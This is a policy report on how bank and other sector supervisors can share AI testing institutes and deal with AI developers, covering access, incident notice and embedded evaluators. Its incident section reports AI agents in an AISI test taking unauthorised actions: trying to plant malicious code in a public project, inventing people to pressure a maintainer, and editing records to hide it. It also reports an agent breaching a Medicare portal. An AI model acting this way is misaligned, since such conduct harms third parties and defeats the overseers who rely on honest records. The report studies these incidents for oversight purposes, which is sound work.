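Regulators in one sector may also be unable to do this work alone, as *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues for policing. The developer of a system that only matches faces has to define a correct match and measure the system's error rate, and evidence from one police force is useful to others. A general-purpose model has no fixed task, so its developer can build it without producing such evidence, and a force can put it to a new use just by writing a prompt. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of these models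 until a national safety body with real independence and authority has produced adequate evidence.

Their argument also implies a limit on what such a body could do. If a model's harms depend on where people use it, a central institute's general tests will miss many of those harms. Someone who knows the sector needs to help the institute design its tests.

### From a supervisor's question to a decision

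Suppose the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is deciding whether to give mid-sized banks three months or a year to separate their payment systems from their office networks. It asks AISI whether an attacker using a model that anyone can buy could get from one employee's laptop to the payment system before the bank's staff stopped the attack. AISI can test that, but it could do much less with a request to say how dangerous the model is.

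The PRA should decide in advance which result would change its mind. It might choose three months if the model succeeds even once in 30 attempts. The number of attempts matters most when the result is reassuring. If a model fails all n attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. That is about 26% after ten failures and just under 10% after thirty.

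AISI can start from its existing simulation of a company network, but the PRA has to make it resemble a bank. To do that, the PRA needs to establish how mid-sized banks connect their payment systems to their other systems, which monitoring tools they use, and how quickly anyone responds at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. It also has to decide whether reading a payment file is serious enough to count as success, or whether the attacker must be able to change one.

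The PRA can answer much of this from its inspections, but sharing the answers could cause the first delay. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that the Bank could not publish some of what it knew about individual firms' defences. Lawyers may take weeks to agree what the PRA can pass to another public body. It is quicker to combine features of several banks into one imaginary bank, so that the test files don't describe any real bank's weaknesses.

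Getting access to a model can cause a longer delay. AISI can buy access to a public model, but criminals sometimes get around the safeguards, so AISI would also want to test the model without them. For a closed model, this requires the cooperation of the developer, who might refuse or agree only if the results stay confidential. AISI doesn't need the developer's cooperation for an open-weight model because it can download the model and remove the safeguards itself.

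An examiner should sit with the testers while they read the records. Suppose the model reaches the payment system in 4 of 30 attempts, each time by finding an administrator's password in a shared folder. AISI can confirm that the attack worked and that the model did not cheat. It can't tell how many real banks keep passwords in shared folders, so the PRA has to check.

If the PRA finds the problem at eleven banks, it could order those eleven to fix it within two weeks and give all of them a year for the more expensive work of separating their networks. This is better than either of the original options, and the PRA can defend it with evidence from the banks. The whole process could plausibly take four to six weeks with a public model and an existing range. It would take longer with an unreleased model or a new range.

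### AISI and the Bank of England

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the money and staff for such work, but no law gives it a role in supervision. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. AISI says its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. Its listed research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards, human control of AI systems and society's resilience as critical sectors adopt AI, but none is specific to finance, health or energy.

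The Bank of England is AISI's best-documented partner among the supervisors. Breeden and Woods wrote in April that the Bank would continue to work with AISI on the risks that frontier AI agents might pose to financial stability. Reuters reported that month that the Bank was also studying with foreign counterparts how agents might affect trading. The subject needs both institutions' expertise because AISI can test whether agents built on the same model make the same mistakes, and the Bank knows which markets would suffer if hundreds of funds sold the same bonds at once. Neither appears to have published results from their joint work or explained how they divide it.

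In the response to Mythos, AISI mainly supplied general evidence, through its published tests and its part in CMORG's May meeting. In July, Bailey cited AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 to show that Mythos was no longer unique. His letter describes the NCSC's help in more detail, and adds about AISI only that the Bank was fortunate to draw on its guidance and expertise.

On the public evidence, British supervisors have used AISI for published research and expert advice. There appears to be no public record of AISI designing a test around a question from a financial, health or energy supervisor, though some of this work may be confidential.

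### American and European counterparts

The closest American equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government standards agency. For most of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its official NIST page describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

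The centre has good access to models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements from 2024, which the government had since renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

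CAISI has fewer resources and less authority. IFP, an American think tank, put its operating budget at $15 million, less than a fifth of AISI's. Its duties in theory include coordinating federal agencies on AI risks, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law establishes these duties, so more money alone might not give it the authority to carry them out.

The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle in July to deal with software flaws rather than models. It collects reports of flaws found by AI, checks that the flaws are real, removes duplicates and tells companies and agencies which to fix first. The Treasury, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War manage it. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, it does not replace the usual channels for reporting flaws or attacks.

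A ranked list of confirmed flaws could help a bank examiner more than another model evaluation would. The examiner could ask every bank which of the twenty most urgent flaws it had repaired, and when. But Gold Eagle can't order repairs. The government had not explained at the launch which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had oversold the programme, though it could help organisations decide what to repair first.

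Banks also have a reason to hold information back. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warns that a bank reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The worry is understandable, since the Treasury helps manage Gold Eagle and also houses the OCC, which supervises national banks. A 2015 federal law protects companies that share certain cyber threat information, including from regulatory enforcement. But in early September, Wiley Rein's lawyers wrote that the law was due to expire at the end of that month unless Congress renewed it.

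The EU is establishing legal power first and adding technical capacity later. Its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them against attack, and the European Commission's AI Office can supervise and fine those developers. The Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. Such a capacity would probably have helped the ECB in April 2026, when most European authorities had no way to test Mythos. But the new testers may have to serve the AI Office's investigations first, and developers may share less with a body that can fine them.

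| Body | What a supervisor could get from it | Power over AI developers | Main drawback for a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Model tests, training and advice | None | Developers can withhold unreleased models |
| CAISSI (US) | Unclassified tests of national-security risks | None | Small budget and no duties set out in law |
| Gold Eagle (US) | Confirmed and ranked software flaws | None | Banks may fear the legal consequences of reporting |
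| AI Office and planned evaluation capacity (EU) | Model tests, probably from 2027 | Can supervise and fine | Testing capacity does not exist yet |

### Institutes that can measure but not enforce

Most countries with an evaluation body have followed the British model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places without a frontier developer of their own, including the UK, the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They classified individual provisions instead of whole documents, and recorded a rule as absent only after completing a set search. Outside experts then checked the findings for each place.

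The researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Of these, 136 dealt with evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, but only six of those were in binding law. Two of the six applied to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Of the 136 provisions, 90 allowed or required organisations to assess themselves and 30 allowed an independent assessor. Some allowed both.

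Eleven jurisdictions had an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings. Schwab and colleagues note that AISI has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. The point about submission is true of unreleased models, but AISI has also tested open-weight ones.

The study covers what official texts require, so it can't show how people behave in practice. It also leaves out defence and national security, where an institute with AISI's connections may have more influence than its public documents suggest. The study's framework draws partly on the EU's AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well.

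Schwab and colleagues see the separation of testing from enforcement as a serious gap, but it matters less for a shared service because the supervisor can supply the enforcement power that the institute lacks. Their figures support this. They found 55 provisions that were only guidance but came from a body able to enforce them, and 15 of those were in four financial-sector documents, including the UK's joint statement of May 2026. Banks have a reason to follow such guidance because they can expect their supervisor to ask about it at the next meeting if they don't.

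But the supervisor has power only over the firms it oversees. If AISI finds that a model's safeguards are weak, the PRA can tell banks to strengthen their defences, but it can't make the developer fix the safeguards. Only a regulator of AI developers could do that, and most of these jurisdictions don't have one.

### What sharing saves and what it risks

Sharing a testing team would save regulators a lot of money. Suppose five regulators each needed six specialists to run their own tests. At £200,000 a person, this would cost £6 million a year. A shared team of ten, plus one specialist at each regulator to question its work, would cost £3 million. Developers are also more likely to trust one secure laboratory with an unreleased model than five.

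A shared team works best when regulators need help at different times, but in a capability shock they all need it at once. If the team could finish one sector test every three weeks and all five regulators applied on the same day, the last would wait 15 weeks for its results. AISI estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so by then models could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long. The team can shorten the queue by testing the model's general abilities once for everyone. It would still have to do the sector-specific work one regulator at a time, or hire more people.

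National security work will probably come first in the queue. AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025 and concentrates on large-scale risks, while CAISI's evaluations are designed to address national security. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon will usually come before a test of whether hospital software built on it misreads drug doses. The regulators with the fewest specialists may therefore wait longest. Security work also narrows the pool of advisers. GovInsider reported that British clearance rules can keep out experts who haven't lived in the country for long.

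Secrecy could also limit how supervisors use CAISI's test findings. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing them. A supervisor might still receive the findings privately, but it could not show them to a bank that challenged its decision. A secret finding is a good reason to inspect the bank, but the supervisor should base any order on what the inspectors find.

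The institutes also depend on developers' goodwill. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, and had no legal duty to submit it. An institute that needs access to the next model may hesitate to tell a regulator that a developer has exaggerated. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened its advice for this reason, but a supervisor should ask which of AISI's conclusions the developer saw before publication and whether any of them changed.

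Finally, a shared adviser's mistakes affect every regulator that relies on it. If five regulators each had an independent adviser with a 10% chance of misjudging a model, all five would be wrong in one case in 100,000, compared with one in ten if they shared an adviser. Real advisers read many of the same documents, so they would make some of the same mistakes and the difference would be smaller. Still, banks, hospitals and power networks depend on one another, so five regulators being too lenient at the same time could do far more damage than one.

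### When the service itself fails

AISI's testing incident in July 2026 showed that an institute can also create risks. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), its testers ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. They gave the models access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see everything the models could do. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

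Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

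The agents' misconduct began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. It had no system for monitoring this kind of test in real time. In some runs it had also set up the task incorrectly, so the task appeared to the agent to have no legitimate solution. AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. Supervisors can easily make the same mistake with a security plan they approved a year ago.

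AISI's openness about the incident is a good reason to trust it, and it planned an independent review by METR. But testing paused after the incident, so a supervisor that needed a test in August could have waited two months. If AISI had been testing a copy of a real bank's network, an agent with internet access might also have published details of the bank's defences.

### Terms for a service agreement

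A supervisor should settle the terms before it needs help, because the institute's staff will be too busy to negotiate during a capability shock. Reasonable response times for different kinds of request might be a telephone call within a day, a written opinion on a developer's claim within a week, an existing test on a new model within two weeks, and a new sector-specific test within three months. If the institute has to suspend testing, it should tell the supervisor the same day and help find another tester.

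The agreement should also set out whom AISI helps first in an emergency. When the Treasury Committee asked who was leading on frontier AI in finance, Bailey replied that regulators, government and national security authorities shared responsibility. Sharing responsibility may work well for everyday cooperation, but it doesn't settle whether AISI should help the Bank or Ofgem first. The regulators could agree to rank requests by how many people would be harmed and how soon the supervisor has to act. Each could also pay for a small amount of staff time reserved for its own requests, so that health and energy regulators would still get help when national security work takes priority.

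Data rights must cover information going both ways. The institute should receive only the firm data that a test requires, with names removed, and keep it off any system that an AI agent could use to reach the internet. It should delete the data on an agreed date. The supervisor needs the full test records as well as the score, and permission to use the results when it makes decisions about a firm. The institute's contracts with developers must allow this, or the supervisor may be unable to see the records of a test it commissioned. The agreement should also state whether the supervisor can take action against a bank over a flaw that the bank reported voluntarily. Without a clear answer, banks may hesitate to report flaws, as the lawyer's warning about Gold Eagle suggests.

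The supervisor should also have the right to a second opinion before any decision that would be hard to reverse. AISI's Australian counterpart could provide one, since the two institutes have agreed to share findings and work together on testing methods, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*. A university or a non-profit such as METR might be more independent, because the two institutes cooperate so closely. Whoever gives the second opinion will need the original test files, and AISI already publishes much of its testing software for others to use. The agreement should require the institute to hand over the files within days, because a second tester who has to rebuild the tests will probably finish after the supervisor has decided.

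## Working with AI developers without depending on them

An AI safety institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, and developers never share some facts about their models outside the company. Even a supervisor with access to a good shared service will therefore want to work with developers itself. This can range from reading a company's published documents to relying on evaluators who work in the company's offices. Closer contact lets outsiders check more, but also gives the company more control over what they see.

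| Depth of contact | What a supervisor can verify | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public system card | What the company claimed and when, so that others can test the claim later | That the company did not leave out awkward results |
| Private briefing | Whether the company's staff can explain a figure under questioning | The records behind the figure, and any subject that nobody raised |
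| Advance notice of a release | Whether the date and description turned out to be right | That the company is not already using something stronger itself |
| Supervised model access | What the model does on the supervisor's own tasks | That other users get the same version, and that the access will last |
| Incident notification | The damage, by asking the organisation that suffered it | That the company noticed every incident and reported it |
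| Evaluators inside the company | Internal records and unreleased models, through the evaluators and within an agreed scope | The evaluators, and whatever the company removes from their report |

Supervisors do not have to work through these levels in order. They can act on a release date or an incident notice without a laboratory, but they will get little from model access if they have nobody to design a test. Advance notice would have been especially valuable in 2026. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, and the UK authorities published their joint statement 38 days after the announcement. With confidential notice in February, the authorities could have had a statement ready on the day Mythos Preview was announced.

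Developers also have results from outside testers, which a supervisor could ask to see before a release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and the GPT-5 tests covered offensive cyber security.

### Anthropic's briefing to the Financial Stability Board

On 18 May 2026, Reuters relayed a report that Anthropic would brief finance ministries and central banks in the Financial Stability Board on the weaknesses that Mythos Preview had found (Palyekar and Parashuraman, 2026). Bailey had requested the briefing. In April he had raised the question of how far the model could identify flaws that attackers could use, which Anthropic's engineers were well placed to answer.

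A single Anthropic briefing for the whole Financial Stability Board made sense because it would include authorities that had no contacts at the company. But neither side appears to have published the briefing's date or contents, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone challenged what Anthropic presented. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* pointed out that the briefing would also leave open the question of access to the model. Bank supervisors were still pressing for direct access or an equivalent arrangement through a regulator.

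Officials need to prepare for such a meeting, as a figure in the same article shows. In Anthropic's internal testing, Mythos Preview reportedly produced a working exploit at the first attempt in more than 83% of cases. It succeeded on 17% of the known flaws in ExploitGym. Both figures can be right because the flaws and the conditions differed, but an official who had heard only the first would greatly overestimate how often the model can exploit a typical published flaw. A specialist would ask how Anthropic chose the flaws and which software defences were switched on.

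### Who got the models, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI ran trusted access programmes, which give vetted organisations models or model functions that the public cannot use. Anthropic chose the members of its programme, Project Glasswing, one by one. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, OpenAI checked the identity of security professionals who wanted fewer restrictions on GPT-5.5. It reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

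| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic's launch partners and more than 50 organisations that maintain critical software get Mythos Preview |
| 23 April | Anyone can buy GPT-5.5 |
| 2 June | News emerges that Anthropic is expanding Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Claude Fable 5, and selected defenders get Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted |
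| 12 June | A US export directive bars foreign users from both, and Anthropic suspends them |
| 26 June | The US lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

The June expansion of Glasswing added the payment network Swift, the New York Stock Exchange and the EU's cyber security agency, according to Crisanto and colleagues. Some Japanese banks had received the model in May. But early access had gone mainly to US-based institutions, and the ESRB notes that even the expanded programme did not reach every EU member state.

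American supervisors were not guaranteed access either. In April, the Federal Reserve joined the Treasury in warning bank chiefs about Anthropic's Mythos model. The Fed had sought early access, according to International Business Times' *The Fed Sought Early Access To Anthropic's Mythos To Address Its Capabilities* (2026), but it lacked the model for at least three months after the warning, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

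Anthropic could defend giving the model to some banks first, because banks can repair their own software and supervisors can't do it for them. But the Federal Reserve then had to learn about the model partly from the banks it supervises. A supervisor could instead spend a day at AISI or its American counterpart, using the institute's laboratory to investigate its own questions. This would be cheaper than a full licence.

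### Nineteen days without access

The US government stopped the expansion abroad just ten days after it became public. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off the events that led to the crackdown. The government cited the risk of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the risk minimal, according to *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026).

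PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) dates the directive to Friday 12 June. It was aimed at foreign users, but Anthropic suspended the models for all customers to comply. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks. Crisanto and colleagues put their number at 100 and say they included banks and government agencies. Foreign users had to wait until the US lifted the controls.

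Security leaders quoted in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* argued that the cut-off put defenders at a disadvantage. They had a point, because a foreign bank halfway through searching its code with Mythos 5 had to stop, without knowing for how long, while a criminal using another company's model could carry on.

Fable 5 was also more restricted when it returned. Crosman (2026) reports in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* that Anthropic had added safeguards that send any request that triggers the security controls to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 could therefore score lower on a cyber test in July than on the same test in early June, even though the underlying model was no weaker. Supervisors should record the date and the safeguards with every result.

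In its July note, the ESRB concluded that access to frontier models "cannot be assumed". Nearly all the leading developers are in the US or China, and France's Mistral is the only prominent one in the EU, so foreign governments can decide whether European banks may use the best models. The ESRB also fears that a government could use access as leverage. The suspension in force when the ESRB wrote was later reversed, but that hardly weakens the argument. Washington could issue another directive, and even without one Anthropic could exclude institutions, as it was still doing with euro-area banks in July.

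Supervisors should not build an inspection method that works with only one company's model. They can keep a copy of a strong open-weight model, which nobody can switch off from abroad, and repeat their main tests on it. Such models trail the closed ones by some months, so the results would slightly understate the threat, but supervisors could still run the tests the next time access to a closed model is interrupted.

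### When the notice comes late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

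The delay would have mattered much more if the effects had been serious. A government that does not know about a breach cannot fix the vulnerability, look for other intruders or warn the people whose records were exposed. The EU sets a much stricter deadline for its banks. Under DORA, a bank must send its supervisor a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

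A supervisor can ask developers for similar deadlines, but it has to specify when the reporting period starts. If it starts when the company confirms a breach, a slow investigation delays the report. Starting it at the first credible sign will produce some false alarms, which take a few phone calls to resolve. But a deadline doesn't help when the company fails to notice an incident. AISI took three days to discover its own agents' misconduct in July, even though it was running the test. The supervisor should therefore also ask how the developer monitors its agents and who reads the alerts.

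The developer should first notify the organisation that suffered the breach, because it can act at once, and then the national cyber agency and the organisation's sector supervisor. A developer may not know who supervises a hospital or a grid operator in another country, so each supervisor should give developers a contact address that staff check at weekends.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

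In December 2026, by contrast, the developers went to the US government before any known harm. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments, passwords and messages. On 5 December, their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

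The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence for the US, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The joint statement did not announce a pause.

Keeping the details secret is reasonable, because a bank can't replace a cryptographic method the way it installs a patch. Its payment cards, its cash machines and the systems of every bank it deals with may all use the same method and have to change together. But the secrecy may not last. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Goldwasser is right,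 secrecy mainly delays the spread of the details, and supervisors can use that delay only if someone tells them about the discovery.

There appears to be no published procedure for passing such a finding to a bank, health or energy supervisor, let alone a foreign one. Ordinary software flaws are easier to handle because somebody owns the software. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI's five-stage plan for flaws found by AI lets the software's maintainers decide who learns first. When the weakness is in a method that thousands of products share, no single maintainer can make that decision, and maintainers would not notify a supervisor by default.

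Supervisors need to know which cryptographic methods firms should stop using and by when, but not how the attack works. A national cyber agency could tell this to one or two officials with security clearance at each supervisor, who could then ask every bank for an inventory of all the cryptographic methods it uses and how long each would take to replace. Because the request would cover every method, it would not reveal which one was weak. Supervisors could start on that inventory now, without waiting for a warning.

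### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators see the private material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says they need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices with company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

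Regulators have reason to work on site because important risks can arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. An outsider who sees only the finished model also learns little about the company's monitoring or how its staff react to warning signs.

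A month later, OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, the non-profit's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read selected internal evaluations. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides any request for more access. It provides computing and equipment but pays no fee.

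Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so readers will at least know where its access was limited.

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research, 2026). It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire is also working with OpenAI, but Mowshowitz thinks its work looks more like a contractor's, since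 its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

Critics interviewed in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such work exist yet. The restriction on conversations is probably the most damaging, because employees can tell an evaluator about problems that nobody thought to write down.

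### What the first reports were able to tell

METR's first reports under the Anthropic arrangement, published on 5 November, show both the value and the limits of inside access. Anthropic's public risk report in August had stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not have known how close the company was to its own threshold.

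METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. It also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a judgment no outsider could have reached from the public report alone.

Readers cannot see most of the evidence for METR's wider conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the redactions and list what was missing. A supervisor can use conclusions based on hidden evidence to decide what to investigate, but would struggle to justify an order to a bank with them, because neither the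 supervisor nor the bank could see the evidence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement is no real check, because METR has too few people, its staff have social ties to people at AI companies (which METR acknowledges), and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR's disagreement over the warning threshold counts against the strongest version of this view, since a captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet. But the objection about authority still holds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank has no right to remove its supervisors.

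The evaluators' questions also differ from a sectoral supervisor's. They study whether models deceive their developers or speed up AI research, and none of the announced projects examines how well a bank or hospital could withstand an attack.

### How contact turns into dependence

Some information exists only inside AI companies. Crisanto and colleagues describe an Anthropic study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic classed 33% of those users as medium or high risk in the first six months and 56% in the second. An examiner would struggle to find a better source on what criminals ask AI to do, and neither a bank nor AISI could compile this data.

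Anthropic decided what counted as high risk, and the study covers only people who used Anthropic's models and got caught. It leaves out a careful attacker using an open-weight model. If the supervisor has no other source, its knowledge will have the same gaps, and it won't notice them.

This kind of informational capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. Officials call the contact who reliably responds, and they base their next questions on that contact's last briefing. They may hesitate to criticise a company publicly if it could respond by cancelling the next briefing. Staff seconded from a developer can create the same dependence inside the supervisor's office. Critics of US aviation oversight saw a similar problem in the regulator's reliance on Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

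The companies' interests can also lead them to overstate or understate risk. A developer that sells security tools to banks has a reason to stress how dangerous frontier models are, but also a reason to play down a weakness in its own safeguards. Supervisors therefore cannot correct for bias by always assuming that the true risk is lower than the company claims.

Supervisors still have more reason to talk to developers than to avoid them, because a supervisor that refuses will get the same claims later from newspapers and vendors. Every few months, a supervisor could list its decisions that rest on a fact supplied by one company and checked by nobody else. If the list is getting longer, the supervisor is becoming dependent on developers.

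### Terms that keep a supervisor independent

The easiest protection is to talk to several developers. A supervisor can send the same written questions to at least three on the same day and compare the answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a similar exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If two companies report that outsiders can get around their safeguards within hours and the third reports no such problem, the third may have better safeguards or may have tested less. A supervisor that had spoken only to the third would not have known to ask which. But developers share some interests, so agreement among them does not prove a claim.

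Before a supervisor bases a decision about a firm on a developer's evaluation, someone independent should check at least one important result by repeating the test. For claims about a particular product, the security team of a bank that uses it could do this. Repeating one well-chosen test takes far less time than repeating the whole evaluation and is usually enough to expose a badly exaggerated claim.

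Records of contact with developers should give the date, the people present, each important claim and whether anyone has checked it. A new official can then take over without relying on the developer's version of past conversations. The supervisor should also publish a list of its meetings, as ministers in many countries do, so that others can see whether one company gets most of its time.

Regulators and developers should put notification terms in writing. A workable agreement might require the developer to give a first notice within 24 hours of the first credible sign of an incident affecting the sector, and a fuller account within 72 hours. It could also require 30 days' confidential notice before the developer releases any model that performs much better on cyber tests than its last one. Supervisors would have to keep such notices secret, since they could move share prices.

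Finally, the developer must have no veto over the supervisor's conclusions. It can have a few working days to correct facts and mark trade secrets, and longer if publication would reveal an unrepaired flaw. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix flaws that assessors find before publication. That is fair if the time is limited, since a company could otherwise delay an embarrassing report by prolonging the repair. If the developer insists on removing evidence, the supervisor should state how much the missing evidence mattered, as METR does.

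### Promises and legal powers

All the arrangements described so far depend on the companies' consent. A company can end a trusted access programme or an embedded assessment without breaking any law that a bank supervisor enforces. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies pledged in September to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is also voluntary. It makes sense to start with voluntary arrangements because they take weeks to set up, while laws take years. But a supervisor should not count on a company to keep its promise when doing so would cost it a great deal.

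The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives them five days to report a serious cyber security breach involving their model, and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Three months would be too long under that code, but developers send these reports to the AI Office, not to the Australian government.

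These powers belong to the AI Office, and a bank supervisor can use them only indirectly. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets a national authority investigating a high-risk AI system ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model. The Office must provide it within 30 days. For a bank's credit-scoring system, that authority is normally the financial supervisor. This route covers only AI that the bank uses. If a criminal attacks the bank with a model the bank doesn't use, the supervisor has no equivalent right to request information. It should agree with the AI Office in advance which incident reports the Office will pass on, and how quickly.

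Britain's critical third parties regime has the same limit, since it covers only the services that a designated company provides to the financial sector. New York comes closest to combining the two roles, with its new authority over frontier developers.

A supervisor with no power over developers can still use its power over their customers. It can expect each bank that buys a frontier model to write deadlines for reporting incidents into the contract and to forward every notice it receives. DORA already requires contracts with technology suppliers to include help during incidents. Contracts for critical functions must also include inspection rights. A developer that ignores a foreign regulator's request may well agree to the same terms when its ten largest banking customers ask for them.

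## What health regulators need and where they can get it

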